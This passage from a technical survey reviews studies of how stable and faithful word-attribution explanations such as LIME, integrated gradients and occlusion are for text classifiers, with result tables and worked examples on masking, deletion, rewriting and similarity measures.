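| Integrated gradients | 0.417 | 0.793 | 0.761 | 0.729 |
| VaPGD | 0.285 | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.853 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.273 | 0.798 | 0.843 | 0.850 |
| Gradient times input | 0.240 | 0.559 | 0.390 | 0.336 |
| Random scores | 0.166 | −0.254 | −0.392 | −0.343 |

VaPGD, a method introduced in the same paper, changes the embeddings in small steps that lower the model score and rates each token by how far its embedding moved. It was the most stable method on all three datasets, although its lead over gradient saliency was small.

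On Yelp, LIME had the best comprehensiveness of any method but a stability of almost zero. Random scores did even worse, at −0.254. Two unrelated rankings of 120 words, the average length of a Yelp review, usually have a correlation within about 0.1 of zero, but the search tries many altered texts and keeps the one with the lowest correlation. Any randomness in LIME would lower its stability in the same way.

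Yin and colleagues ran LIME with between 100 and 800 altered copies of each text, which is few for estimating 120 weights and leaves a lot of randomness in the explanations. LIME's stability also fell as the texts got longer, from 0.458 on SST-2 (19 tokens on average) to 0.115 on AG News (36 tokens) and 0.002 on Yelp. For the BiLSTM, it fell from 0.563 to 0.292 and 0.137. Sampling noise would produce this pattern, because a longer text has more weights to estimate from the same number of copies.

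Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured LIME's instability on unedited text. They varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 copies. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82% for tweets and 71.5% for film reviews, the longest of the three. A fair test of LIME therefore needs a control that runs it twice on the same text.

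They also recommend leaving the most important words alone, since replacing them naturally changes the explanation. Yin and colleagues instead tried to replace the top-ranked words first. In one example that leaves the most important words alone, a model predicted peptic ulcers from a patient's description. Changing "gets worse" to "becomes worse" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place to eleventh in LIME's explanation.

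The substitutes that Yin and colleagues print are often poor. In one news story, "general motors" became "comprehensive motors" and "billion" became "trillion". In another, oil was priced per "canon" instead of per "barrel". Two of the printed BERT examples also exceeded the cap on the change in score, with changes of 0.12 and 0.15, probably because the procedure stopped only after a swap had passed the cap.

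Rank correlation also has the usual weakness of giving constant explanations a perfect score. For example, an explanation that always ranks words by their order in the text would have a stability of 1, because replacing one word with another leaves every position unchanged.

### A Lipschitz ratio for text

Yin and colleagues limited the number of swaps but did not otherwise consider how different the two texts were. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, restored the division by distance. For a text s, they define

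k(s) = the maximum of d(s, s′) / D(s, s′) over nearby texts s′ with the same predicted class

Here d is the distance between the explanations and D the distance between the texts:

d = (1 − r) / 2

D = (1 − c) / 2

The correlation r between the two lists of attributions is 1 if they rise and fall in proportion and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. The cosine similarity c is computed from a sentence encoder's embeddings. Both distances range from 0 to 1, and a high k means an unstable explanation. Ivankay and colleagues also tried using the relative increase in perplexity as D.

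One of their examples is the text "press the delete key", which a model classified as a negative film review. They compared two replacements for "press":

| Replacement | Correlation | Similarity | Explanation distance d | Text distance D | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hit" | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.525 | about 0.0175 | 30 |
| "newspaper" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | about 0.18 | 1.1 |

The explanation distances are calculated from the correlations. For "hit", the distance is (1 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.525. The text distances are the values that give the printed k. They match the printed similarities only if those similarities are already rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that D is 1 minus the similarity. If the printed similarities were plain cosine similarities, k would be 52.5 and 2.

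"Hit" is a sensible replacement for "press", and it changed the explanation more than "newspaper", which is a synonym only in another sense. The ratio k is rightly higher for "hit". But most of the 27-fold difference comes from the text distance, which is about 10 times smaller for "hit", while the explanation distance is only 2.6 times larger.

Dividing by such small distances makes k imprecise. A similarity of 0.98 could be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985 before rounding, which would put k between 21 and 35. Similarities can easily differ by that much between encoders, so values of k are comparable only if they come from the same encoder. The correlation is also imprecise, because this text has only five tokens, including the period. Two unrelated lists of five numbers often have a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most -0.5.

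The sentence encoder can also give high similarity scores to texts with different meanings. Ivankay and colleagues took their substitutes from a masked language model, which changed the headline "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers". Ben is Ben Roethlisberger, who played for the Steelers, but the similarity was 0.97. In another text, Intel's new "chip" became a "specification", with a similarity of 0.98. Because the meaning changed in these cases, a change in the explanation may have been appropriate.

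The second edit also raised the probability of the predicted class from 0.78 to 0.95. Ivankay and colleagues allow this edit because the predicted class stayed the same, but a cap of 0.1 on the change in probability would have excluded it.

The choice of substitutes strongly affected the results. Ivankay and colleagues compared substitutes from the masked model with synonyms from a fixed set of embeddings, which an earlier procedure had used, across 16 combinations of models and attribution methods. For most combinations, the masked model increased the estimated instability by 30% to 50% when distance was measured with a sentence encoder, and by 50% to 150% when it was measured with perplexity. They took this as evidence that their procedure estimates the true maximum more closely. That is correct under their definition, but some of the increase may come from edits that the encoder wrongly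 scores as harmless.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

LIME's explanations of text usually reach people as a ranked list of words, and there are many ways to compare two such lists. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, tried nine of them on LIME's explanations of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The nine measures are variants of four basic ones:

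- The Jaccard index is the number of words in both lists divided by the number of words in either.
- Rank-biased overlap compares the top word, then the top two, then the top three and so on. A setting p between 0 and 1 determines how much the lower ranks count.
- Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved.
- Kendall's tau normally counts the pairs of words that have switched order. The formula in the paper instead counts the positions that hold a different word.

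The weighted versions give more importance to words with larger LIME weights. Burger and colleagues called an explanation unstable if they could find an altered text whose explanation had a similarity to the original below a threshold. The table gives the share of unstable explanations at three thresholds for descriptions of medical symptoms. The second column shows each measure's score for one pair of explanations, from a patient's text about heartburn. The edits changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked".

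| Measure | Similarity, heartburn text | Unstable, threshold 30% | Unstable, threshold 50% | Unstable, threshold 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kendall, weighted | 0.48 | 42% | 72% | 84% |
| Spearman | 0.50 | 18% | 92% | 100% |
| Spearman, weighted | 0.50 | 4% | 60% | 94% |
| Jaccard | 0.72 | 6% | 98% | 100% |
| Jaccard, weighted | 0.90 | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 6% | 24% | 24% |
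| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 0.69 | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.74 | 0% | 8% | 28% |

At a threshold of 50%, LIME is almost always stable by one measure and never stable by another. This comparison is somewhat limited because each measure also guided the choice of edits, and each percentage comes from only 50 texts. But even in the heartburn column, where all nine measures scored the same pair of explanations, the scores range from 0.10 to 0.90.

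Much of the disagreement comes from the formulas. If the last of ten words moves to the top, every other word moves down one place. All ten positions then hold a different word, so the similarity under the printed Kendall formula is zero. Under the usual Kendall's tau, only 9 of the 45 pairs have switched order. The 100% figures are therefore weak evidence about LIME. Burger and colleagues also consider this measure useless here, because LIME's randomness alone is enough to trigger it.

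Rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 mostly depends on the top word. The similarity is at least about 0.69 when that word stays the same, even if the rest of the list is completely different, and at most 0.5 when that word changes. Thresholds of 50% and 60% therefore both test whether the top word changed, which is why both give 24%. In the heartburn example, "heartburn" stayed in first place, which accounts for about 0.69 of the 0.75 similarity.

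Most of these measures also penalize an explanation for naming the new word. If "vomit" becomes "puked" in the text, "vomit" can't appear in the new list, even if the model treats the two words identically. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives partial credit for synonyms, based on the similarity of their embeddings. In one example, a patient's "really sick" became "real sickly" and "worried" became "alarmed":

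| Rank | Original explanation | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The two lists share four words out of ten, so the Jaccard index is 0.40. Partial credit for synonyms raises it to 0.64, which corresponds to about 0.8 for each of the three synonym pairs. The Kendall score rises from 0 to 0.23, because "worried" and "alarmed" are both in third place and "sick" and "sickly" are both in fifth, and 2 × 0.8 / 7 is 0.23. This is still far too low, because 16 of the 21 possible pairs of words keep their order if each synonym counts as the word it replaced.

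Partial credit can go to the wrong words, because opposites can have similar embeddings. Burger repeated the experiments with a thesaurus instead of embeddings and reached the same main conclusions. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, combine the nine-measure comparison with synonym credit and argue that some earlier findings of instability may be inaccurate. This criticism applies less to Yin and colleagues or Ivankay and colleagues, who compare attributions position by position, which automatically matches each replacement to the original word.

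Newer work has the same difficulty. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests the attribution method RISE on rephrased prompts. The rank correlation averaged 0.69, while the overlap of the top five words was 0.86. These explanations would seem fairly stable to someone who reads only the top five words, but might not to someone who uses the whole ranking.

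### The explanation method or the model

A low stability score can come from the explanation method or from the model. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which caused their low scores. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) cites studies supporting each possibility. It adds that users have their own ideas of which cases are similar and may take unstable explanations as a sign that the system is unfair.

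Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate instability caused by the model from instability caused by the explanation method. They added noise either to the word embeddings, which affects the model, or to the model's output probabilities, which affects only the explanation method. They tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values. Noise in the embeddings changed the word rankings, and more noise changed them more, while noise in the probabilities made almost no difference. They concluded that the model is probably the main source of instability.

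The second result may simply follow from how the noise was added. In the paper's formula, the noise has one value per class and does not depend on the input. If every altered copy of a text gets the same noise, the probabilities shift and rescale in the same way for every copy. The words' effects then all grow or shrink by the same factor, and their ranking stays the same. At the highest level, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of a probability. Fresh noise of that size for every copy should have scrambled the rankings, so the noise was probably shared. If so, the experiment does not show how the methods respond to irregular outputs.

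*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that applies one explanation method, occlusion, to six models. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which process a whole text at once and are often used with a classifier on top. Qwen and Llama are decoders, which predict the next token, as chatbots do. The decoders date from 2024 and have 7 to 70 billion parameters, compared with little more than 0.1 billion for the encoders.

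Zhang and colleagues took 200 texts from each of three datasets and altered them in one of six ways: swapping characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, or translating the text into German and back. They made most of these edits at three strengths, changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words. The table gives the averages over all edits.

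| Model | Top word changed | Overlap of top five words | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 0.616 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 0.604 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 14.7% | 0.849 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 15.0% | 0.850 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 11.9% | 0.866 | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 8.3% | 0.894 | 98.5% |

The overlap is a Jaccard index, so 0.616 means the two lists shared about 3.8 of their five words, and 0.894 means about 4.7. The encoders' labels changed less often, but their explanations changed much more.

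This gap came from the harsher edits, such as deleting words, which changed the top word in 83.4% of cases for encoders and 19.8% for decoders. Many of these edits damage the text, so it may be appropriate for the explanation to change. Synonyms and back-translation changed the top word in only about 3% of cases for encoders and 2% for decoders. Even the 3% is hard to interpret, because some texts probably weren't edited. The number of words to replace is rounded down, so the weakest setting leaves a 19-word review unchanged.

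All six models were explained with the same method, so the differences in the table must come from the models or from how occlusion interacts with them. Zhang and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effects of architecture and size, because every decoder was far larger than the encoders. They also warn that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading.

The decoders' advantage could also be partly an artifact of ties. If a model is so confident that removing any one word leaves the probability at 1.000, occlusion rates every word zero. Zhang and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, so the "top word" would be the first word both before and after most edits. They recognize that very confident models could look stable for reasons like this, but their check only excludes cases in which the label changed, which for BERT is less than 1% of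 cases, and it doesn't address ties. Reporting how often all the words tied would show whether ties explain part of the advantage.

Large differences between models also appear in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), which scores the consistency of explanations before and after paraphrasing. On film reviews from SST-2, BERT's score fell from 0.110 to 0.095 after paraphrasing, and attributions shifted even when the label stayed the same. But RoBERTa scored about 0.2 and DistilBERT below 0.01, so the choice of model affected the score far more than paraphrasing did.

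Stability also depends on the explanation method. When Zhang and colleagues compared two methods on the same 180 altered texts for BERT, the top word changed in 74.4% of cases with LIME and 58.9% with occlusion. LIME's random sampling may account for some of this difference.

A logistic regression on word counts would allow a cleaner test, because replacing one word does not affect what the other words contribute to the log-odds. If LIME explained this model's log-odds, any change in its attributions for the other words would be LIME's error. Running LIME twice on the unedited text would show how much of that error comes from random sampling.

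## Fidelity of text explanations when words are hidden or deleted

Infidelity tests whether an explanation is wrong about the model, as even a stable explanation can be. To apply it to text, researchers must first choose how to hide or alter words. The table shows eight ways of doing this to "superb" in the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb".

| Method | What the model receives | What the change in score measures |
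|---|---|---|
| Embedding noise | The word's vector plus small random amounts | Sensitivity to changes too small to produce another word |
| Zeroed embedding | A vector of zeros in its place | The effect of a vector that belongs to no word |
| Mask token | A token that stands for a blank | The effect of a blank in that position |
| Attention masking | The whole review, but the other tokens cannot use "superb" | The effect of ignoring the word without moving the others |
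| Deletion | "The plot drags but the acting is" | The effect of a shorter text, which may not be a sentence |
| Partial masking | A weakened version of the word's vector | The effect of fading the word out |
| Averaging over replacements | Many reviews, each with a likely word in that position | The effect of not knowing the word, given the rest of the review |
| Rewriting | A new review, such as one that ends in "dreadful" | The effect of a different but fluent text |

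Partial masking comes from the "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) describes soft comprehensiveness as removing a share of each token's embedding that depends on the token's importance score, instead of removing a fixed number of tokens completely. But this makes the perturbation depend on the explanation. Two explanations of the same review are tested on different altered inputs, and an explanation that gave every token the top score would hide the whole text. A version for infidelity would have to choose the shares at random instead.

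### One score for hundreds of numbers

Computing infidelity requires matching a token's single attribution score to changes in the hundreds of entries of its embedding. Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding has two entries and that the classifier's output is linear in them. If the embedding of "superb" is (0.5, −0.3) and the slopes of the output are (0.6, −0.5), the token's contribution relative to a vector of zeros is (0.6 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × −0.3) = 0.45.

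| Change to "superb" | Amount subtracted | Actual drop | Drop predicted from the single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | (0.01, 0.02) | −0.004 | undefined |
| Half masked | (0.25, −0.15) | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Zeroed | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mask token at (0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| "Excellent" at (0.4, −0.3) | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| "Dreadful" at (−0.1, 0.4) | (0.6, −0.7) | 0.71 | 0.45 |

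The two slopes predict every row exactly. The single score works only when the change moves the whole vector toward the baseline used to measure the contribution. It cannot distinguish "excellent" from "dreadful", and it gives no defined prediction for noise. Copying 0.45 onto both entries would give a predicted drop of 0.45 × 0.03 = 0.0135, but the score rises by 0.004.

When a word is replaced by a mask token, its contribution should be measured relative to the mask token's embedding. In the example, that contribution would be 0.44. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) makes this adjustment for integrated gradients by using a row of mask embeddings as the baseline instead of zeros. For plain gradients, however, it adds up the slopes. In the example, this gives 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is the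 drop from lowering both entries by 1, not from hiding the word.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, warn that positive and negative entries can cancel out when a method adds them up, so an important token may get an attribution of zero. If the embedding of "superb" were (0.5, 0.6), for instance, its contribution would be 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. This value would be correct for zeroing the vector, which would leave the model's score unchanged, but replacing "superb" with another word could still change the score a lot.

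Deleting words shortens the text, so there is no vector to subtract. We can instead represent the review as a list of eight 1s, one per word, and subtract 1 from the entry for each deleted word. With the earlier contributions of +0.45 for "superb" and −0.21 for "drags", deleting both words should lower the score by 0.24, from 0.82 to 0.58. If it actually fell to 0.55, the squared error would be 0.03² = 0.0009. The same list works for mask tokens, averages and rewrites if the contributions measure the effect of hiding words in the same way.

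Random rewrites add an error that no attribution can remove. If a program replaces "superb" with "excellent" half the time and with "dreadful" the other half, the drop is 0.06 or 0.71. The best single prediction is the average, 0.385, but it is off by 0.325 every time, so the infidelity cannot go below 0.325², or about 0.106. In general,

infidelity for one hidden word = (predicted drop − average drop)² + variance of the drop

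Averaging the scores over the replacements before comparing them with the prediction removes the variance.

### What the model learned about blanks

Most of these methods produce out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from anything the model saw in training. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the second comma with the padding token, which normally fills up short texts to a standard length, the probability fell to 0.890. That makes the comma look important, although a reader would hardly notice its absence. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to neural networks tending to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

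Hase and colleagues object to replacing words for a different reason. They argue that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, but that the model's response to an unfamiliar token depends largely on other things, such as its random starting weights. They reject the common complaint that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information disappeared or because the input looked strange. For a given trained model, they say, the cause is clear, because replacing the words changed the output.

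Their example is a BERT classifier trained to judge single words. Hiding the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. Suppose two training runs produce the same score for every real word, such as 0.95 for "superb" and 0.60 for "fine", but the mask token scores 0.3 in the first run and 0.7 in the second. The attribution for "superb" is then 0.65 in the first run and 0.25 in the second, and the attribution for "fine" changes from +0.30 to −0.10.

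Both sets of numbers correctly describe how their model responds to a blank, and both would have an infidelity of zero if the test used mask tokens. Low infidelity on out-of-distribution inputs is therefore evidence of faithfulness only to the model's behavior on such inputs. A reader who wants to know how the model treats ordinary reviews needs a further reason to think that its behavior on the two kinds of input is related.

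Hase and colleagues tested which ways of hiding tokens disturb a model least. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that agree, conflict or do neither. They then hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least with attention masking and mask tokens. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeroed embeddings than with mask tokens.

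Averaging over likely replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it was the only method compared that produces natural text. This may be partly because the researchers took a majority vote over ten random choices of hidden tokens for the other four methods, but could run averaging on only one. Accuracy is also a questionable measure of how unfamiliar a text is, because a classifier should change its answer if a replacement turns "superb" into "dreadful".

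To fix this, they add a copy of every training text with most of its tokens hidden and the same label. Training on these copies lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with hidden words by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the differences between the ways of hiding words.

Training with hidden words also changed the scores of explanations. The table shows comprehensiveness, in percentage points of probability, for BERT trained in the usual way and for BERT trained with hidden words. The SST-2 texts were short enough for Hase and colleagues to find the best possible explanation by trying every combination of words.

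| Dataset | Explanation | Usual training | Training with hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | LIME | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| SST-2 | Best possible | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| SNLI | LIME | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI | Integrated gradients | 34.0 | 43.2 |

LIME's score on SST-2 fell by almost 7 points, but so did the best possible score. LIME reached 93% of the maximum in both cases, so it was no worse at finding important words. Both scores fell because the model had become harder to push toward a different answer. On SNLI, by contrast, LIME's lead over integrated gradients shrank from 48 points to 32, so the change in training also affected the comparison between methods.

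Retraining produces a different model, whose explanations do not describe a classifier that a company has already deployed. Hase and colleagues recommend using the retrained model for the task itself, which is possible only for someone who controls the training.

### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Crothers and colleagues show that models can respond very differently to hidden words. They replaced the words of each text with an unknown-word token, starting with the most important according to integrated gradients, until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of words they had to hide. On Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not, BERT and RoBERTa had similar F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances the two classes) of 90.3 and 90.7, but their fidelity scores were 30.4 and 11.8.

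The gap does not show that RoBERTa's explanations were worse. RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same on 86% of the comments, however many words were missing, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and hiding words in a harmless comment should not make it toxic. Keeping the same prediction was therefore arguably the better behavior, even though it worsened RoBERTa's score.

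A film review in the same paper shows how this affects an additive explanation. The model was 99.1% sure that "The beautiful images and solemn words" was positive. Hiding "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability to 71.7%. Hiding "The" as well raised it to 86.0%, and hiding "and" raised it to 94.8%, with only "words" left. To predict these last two steps, an attribution would have to give "The" and "and" scores of −14.3 and −8.8 points, although neither word is strongly negative in the full sentence.

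Crothers and colleagues still consider such tests useful for comparing explanations of the same model. Infidelity can be used for the same purpose, but the example suggests reporting results separately for texts with few and many hidden words. An attribution that fits a sentence with one hidden word may fail on a sentence with five, and a single average would not show which kind of text caused the error.

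### The case for averaging over replacements

Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid unnatural texts altogether. They used BERT's ability to fill in blanks to estimate how likely each word is in the hidden position, and calculated

averaged score = the sum over words w of (likelihood of w) × (model score with w in the text)

The attribution is the difference between the log-odds of the original score and those of the average. In the "great fun" review, replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so this replacement lowers the average by about 0.001. The padding token reduced the odds of a positive review from 47:1 to about 8:1. If the other likely replacements don't change the score, averaging reduces the odds only to about 44:1, and the comma's attribution is close to zero.

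In their main test, Kim and colleagues replaced the top-ranked words one by one, up to 20% of the text, and calculated the area under the curve of the model's score. A lower area means the top-ranked words mattered more to the score. Averaging gave an area of 0.497 on SST-2, compared with 0.528 for the padding token.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) object in *Double Trouble* that this test favors methods that use BERT to fill in missing words, because the test does so too. They also ran a version that deletes the words instead. The table compares averaging with occlusion by deletion, and lower scores are better.

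| Dataset | Words in the test | Averaging | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | Replaced by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | Deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores best on the test that hides words the same way it does, much as SHAP did best under its own perturbations. This does not invalidate either test, but neither can show which explanation is better in general.

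Pham and colleagues also object to the method itself. If p is the likelihood of the original word, the change in probability is

(1 − p) × (original score − average score with other words)

In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, so hiding it can change the classifier's probability by at most 0.0003. "Air" and "balloons" are also easy to guess from the other words. All three words therefore get attributions near zero, even if the classifier relies entirely on the phrase. Using log-odds helps only if the score is extremely close to 0 or 1.

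Near-zero attributions are correct as a measure of how much each word adds to what the rest of the text already implies. But most users want to know which words the classifier relies on, and for them the objection is decisive. Hiding the whole phrase at once would avoid much of the problem, and Pham and colleagues suggest that averaging may be more useful for phrases than for single words.

Their other evidence against averaging is weaker. When they replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights, 62% of the attributions from averaging changed sign on SST-2, compared with 71% for deletion. They count the higher figure as better, but if the signs before and after were unrelated, only half would change, so it is not clear that 71% is better. In another test, they removed each method's top-ranked words from the training and test texts and retrained the classifier. Only one of six comparisons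 showed a statistically significant difference, and it favored deletion. This supports their conclusion that averaging is no better than deletion, but it is little evidence that averaging is worse.

The benefit of natural replacements seems to depend on how many words are missing. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points on Pham and colleagues' three datasets, so replacements could do little to improve occlusion. LIME hides about half the words in a typical copy of the text, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling LIME's blanks with BERT's top suggestions slightly but consistently improved its results in the retraining tests. It did not bring the explanations closer to the words people had marked as important, but that comparison tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

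### Rewriting by a language model

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, go further and have a second language model, the editor, rewrite the hidden parts of a text. They trained the editor on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens missing, each followed by its label and the complete original. The test then works as follows:

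1. Hide the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest.
2. Give the editor the remaining text and the label that the classifier considered second most likely.
3. Let the editor fill the gaps, and check whether the classifier changes its answer.
4. If it does not, hide another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A method that needs fewer hidden tokens counts as more faithful. The classifier was Gemma-2b, either fine-tuned for the task or in its general instruction-tuned version. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh checked whether the new texts were natural for the classifier by measuring the probability it assigned to them. They called a text out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the share of such texts on SST-2 across three attribution methods.

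| Way of hiding words | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Fine-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Attention masking | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Rewriting, three editors | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The best way to hide a word depends on the model. Mask tokens and attention masking, which disturbed BERT and RoBERTa least in Hase and colleagues' comparison, were among the worst choices for the instruction-tuned Gemma model. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on text containing mask tokens, while Gemma was pretrained to predict the next token in ordinary text.

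The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign that the model handles damaged text well. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erases general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognize unusual text. The figures may therefore be low because the fine-tuned model has become worse at recognizing unnatural text.

The rewriting test only requires an attribution to find words that an editor can change to reverse the classifier's answer, whereas infidelity requires it to predict how much the output changes. On SST-2, with the smallest editor and the fine-tuned classifier, reversing the answer took an average of 33.5% of the tokens when they were chosen by the length of their gradients, 44.6% when they were chosen at random, and 45.7% when they were chosen by integrated gradients. Texts that never changed class were counted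 as 50%.

Integrated gradients thus did no better than chance, but the test may favor gradient length. The length of a gradient is the largest change in score that a small step of fixed size can produce in any direction, and the editor is likewise used to find replacements that change the answer. Integrated gradients measured contributions relative to a vector of zeros, which the editor never uses. Gradient length would be a poor choice for infidelity because it is never negative, so it cannot show whether hiding a word raises or lowers the score.

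Tests that use natural text can be flawed too. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor might exploit a shortcut in the classifier, changing its answer through a word that has little to do with the task. Rewriting long texts also takes a lot of computation.

### One method on tables, images and text

Differences in how researchers hide words make it hard to compare results on text with results on images. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) allows a more direct comparison because it tests the same method, LINEX, on tables, images and text. LINEX changes how LIME fits its weighted sum by resampling the altered copies into two sets and looking for weights that suit both. If the features vary independently and the two sets give a feature weights with the same sign, LINEX keeps the one closer to zero. If the signs differ, it sets the weight to zero.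 For example, separate weights of 0.5 and 0.4 for "superb" would become 0.4, while −0.2 and +0.1 for "drags" would become 0.

Their "infidelity" is the average absolute difference between the model's output and the weighted sum's output at the original input. Unlike the infidelity of Yeh and colleagues, it involves no perturbation. A weighted sum with the wrong weights can still score well if its total is right, so this measure is a weak check on the weights of individual words.

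The table gives results for randomly altered copies and for realistic ones. The realistic copies came from a trained generator or, for medical costs, from the training data. The comparison methods for realistic copies were MeLIME and, for medical costs, MAPLE. Lower scores are better.

| Data | LIME, random | LINEX, random | Rival, realistic | LINEX, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers (table) | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
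| Medical costs (table) | 0.158 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.098 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 0.162 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.191 | 0.186 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Film reviews (text) | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.053 |

With random copies, LINEX had a lower error than LIME on all five datasets. But the difference on film reviews was 0.010, with standard errors over 0.03, so the data do not show an advantage on text. With realistic copies, LINEX had a clearly higher error than LIME on film reviews and Fashion-MNIST, but a lower error on CIFAR-10. Its success on CIFAR-10 would therefore have been a poor guide to its results on Fashion-MNIST or film reviews.

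On the film reviews, MeLIME's error on the review being explained was about half of LINEX's. But when Dhurandhar and colleagues used the explanation of one review to predict the model's output for a similar one, LINEX had the lower error, 0.361 against 0.391. Both of these errors are large for a probability, since a constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5.

### Words or sentences

Hiding whole sentences is another way to keep the remaining text natural. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) removed either a random sentence or the same number of random words from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. It compared BERT's embeddings of the altered and original passages using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The distance was 8.6 after removing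 words and 4.1 after removing a sentence.

They then trained a classifier to distinguish the embeddings of original passages from those of altered ones. For most language models, it could hardly detect a missing sentence but easily detected five missing words. For RoBERTa, it could also detect the missing sentence, though less easily than the missing words.

Hiding or deleting whole sentences instead of individual words also reduces the number of possible perturbations. The passages in one of their datasets average 138 words in about five sentences. There are roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to keep or remove the words but only about 34 ways to keep or remove the sentences, so 20 runs of the model cover more than half of the possibilities.

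Rychener and colleagues tested faithfulness on a model that decided whether a passage could answer a question, and they counted the sentence containing the answer as the correct explanation. Their sentence-based method scored 88.6 out of 100 with 10 altered copies of the passage, while LIME scored 37.7 with 10 copies and 58.0 with 100. The comparison favors sentences, because the correct explanation was a sentence and LIME had to estimate over a hundred word weights from very few copies. It also assumes that the model used the sentence with the answer. Rychener and colleagues accept that words may be the better unit for short texts such as tweets.

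The film review is a single sentence, so a sentence-based explanation contains only one attribution, 0.32, which is the drop from the review's score of 0.82 to the 0.50 of an empty review. Its infidelity is exactly zero because the only possible perturbation removes that sentence, and the attribution matches the resulting drop. But the explanation does not show that "superb" and "drags" affect the score in opposite directions. Larger units leave fewer combinations to predict, so infidelities for word-based and sentence-based explanations are comparable only if the test hides the same parts of the text for both.

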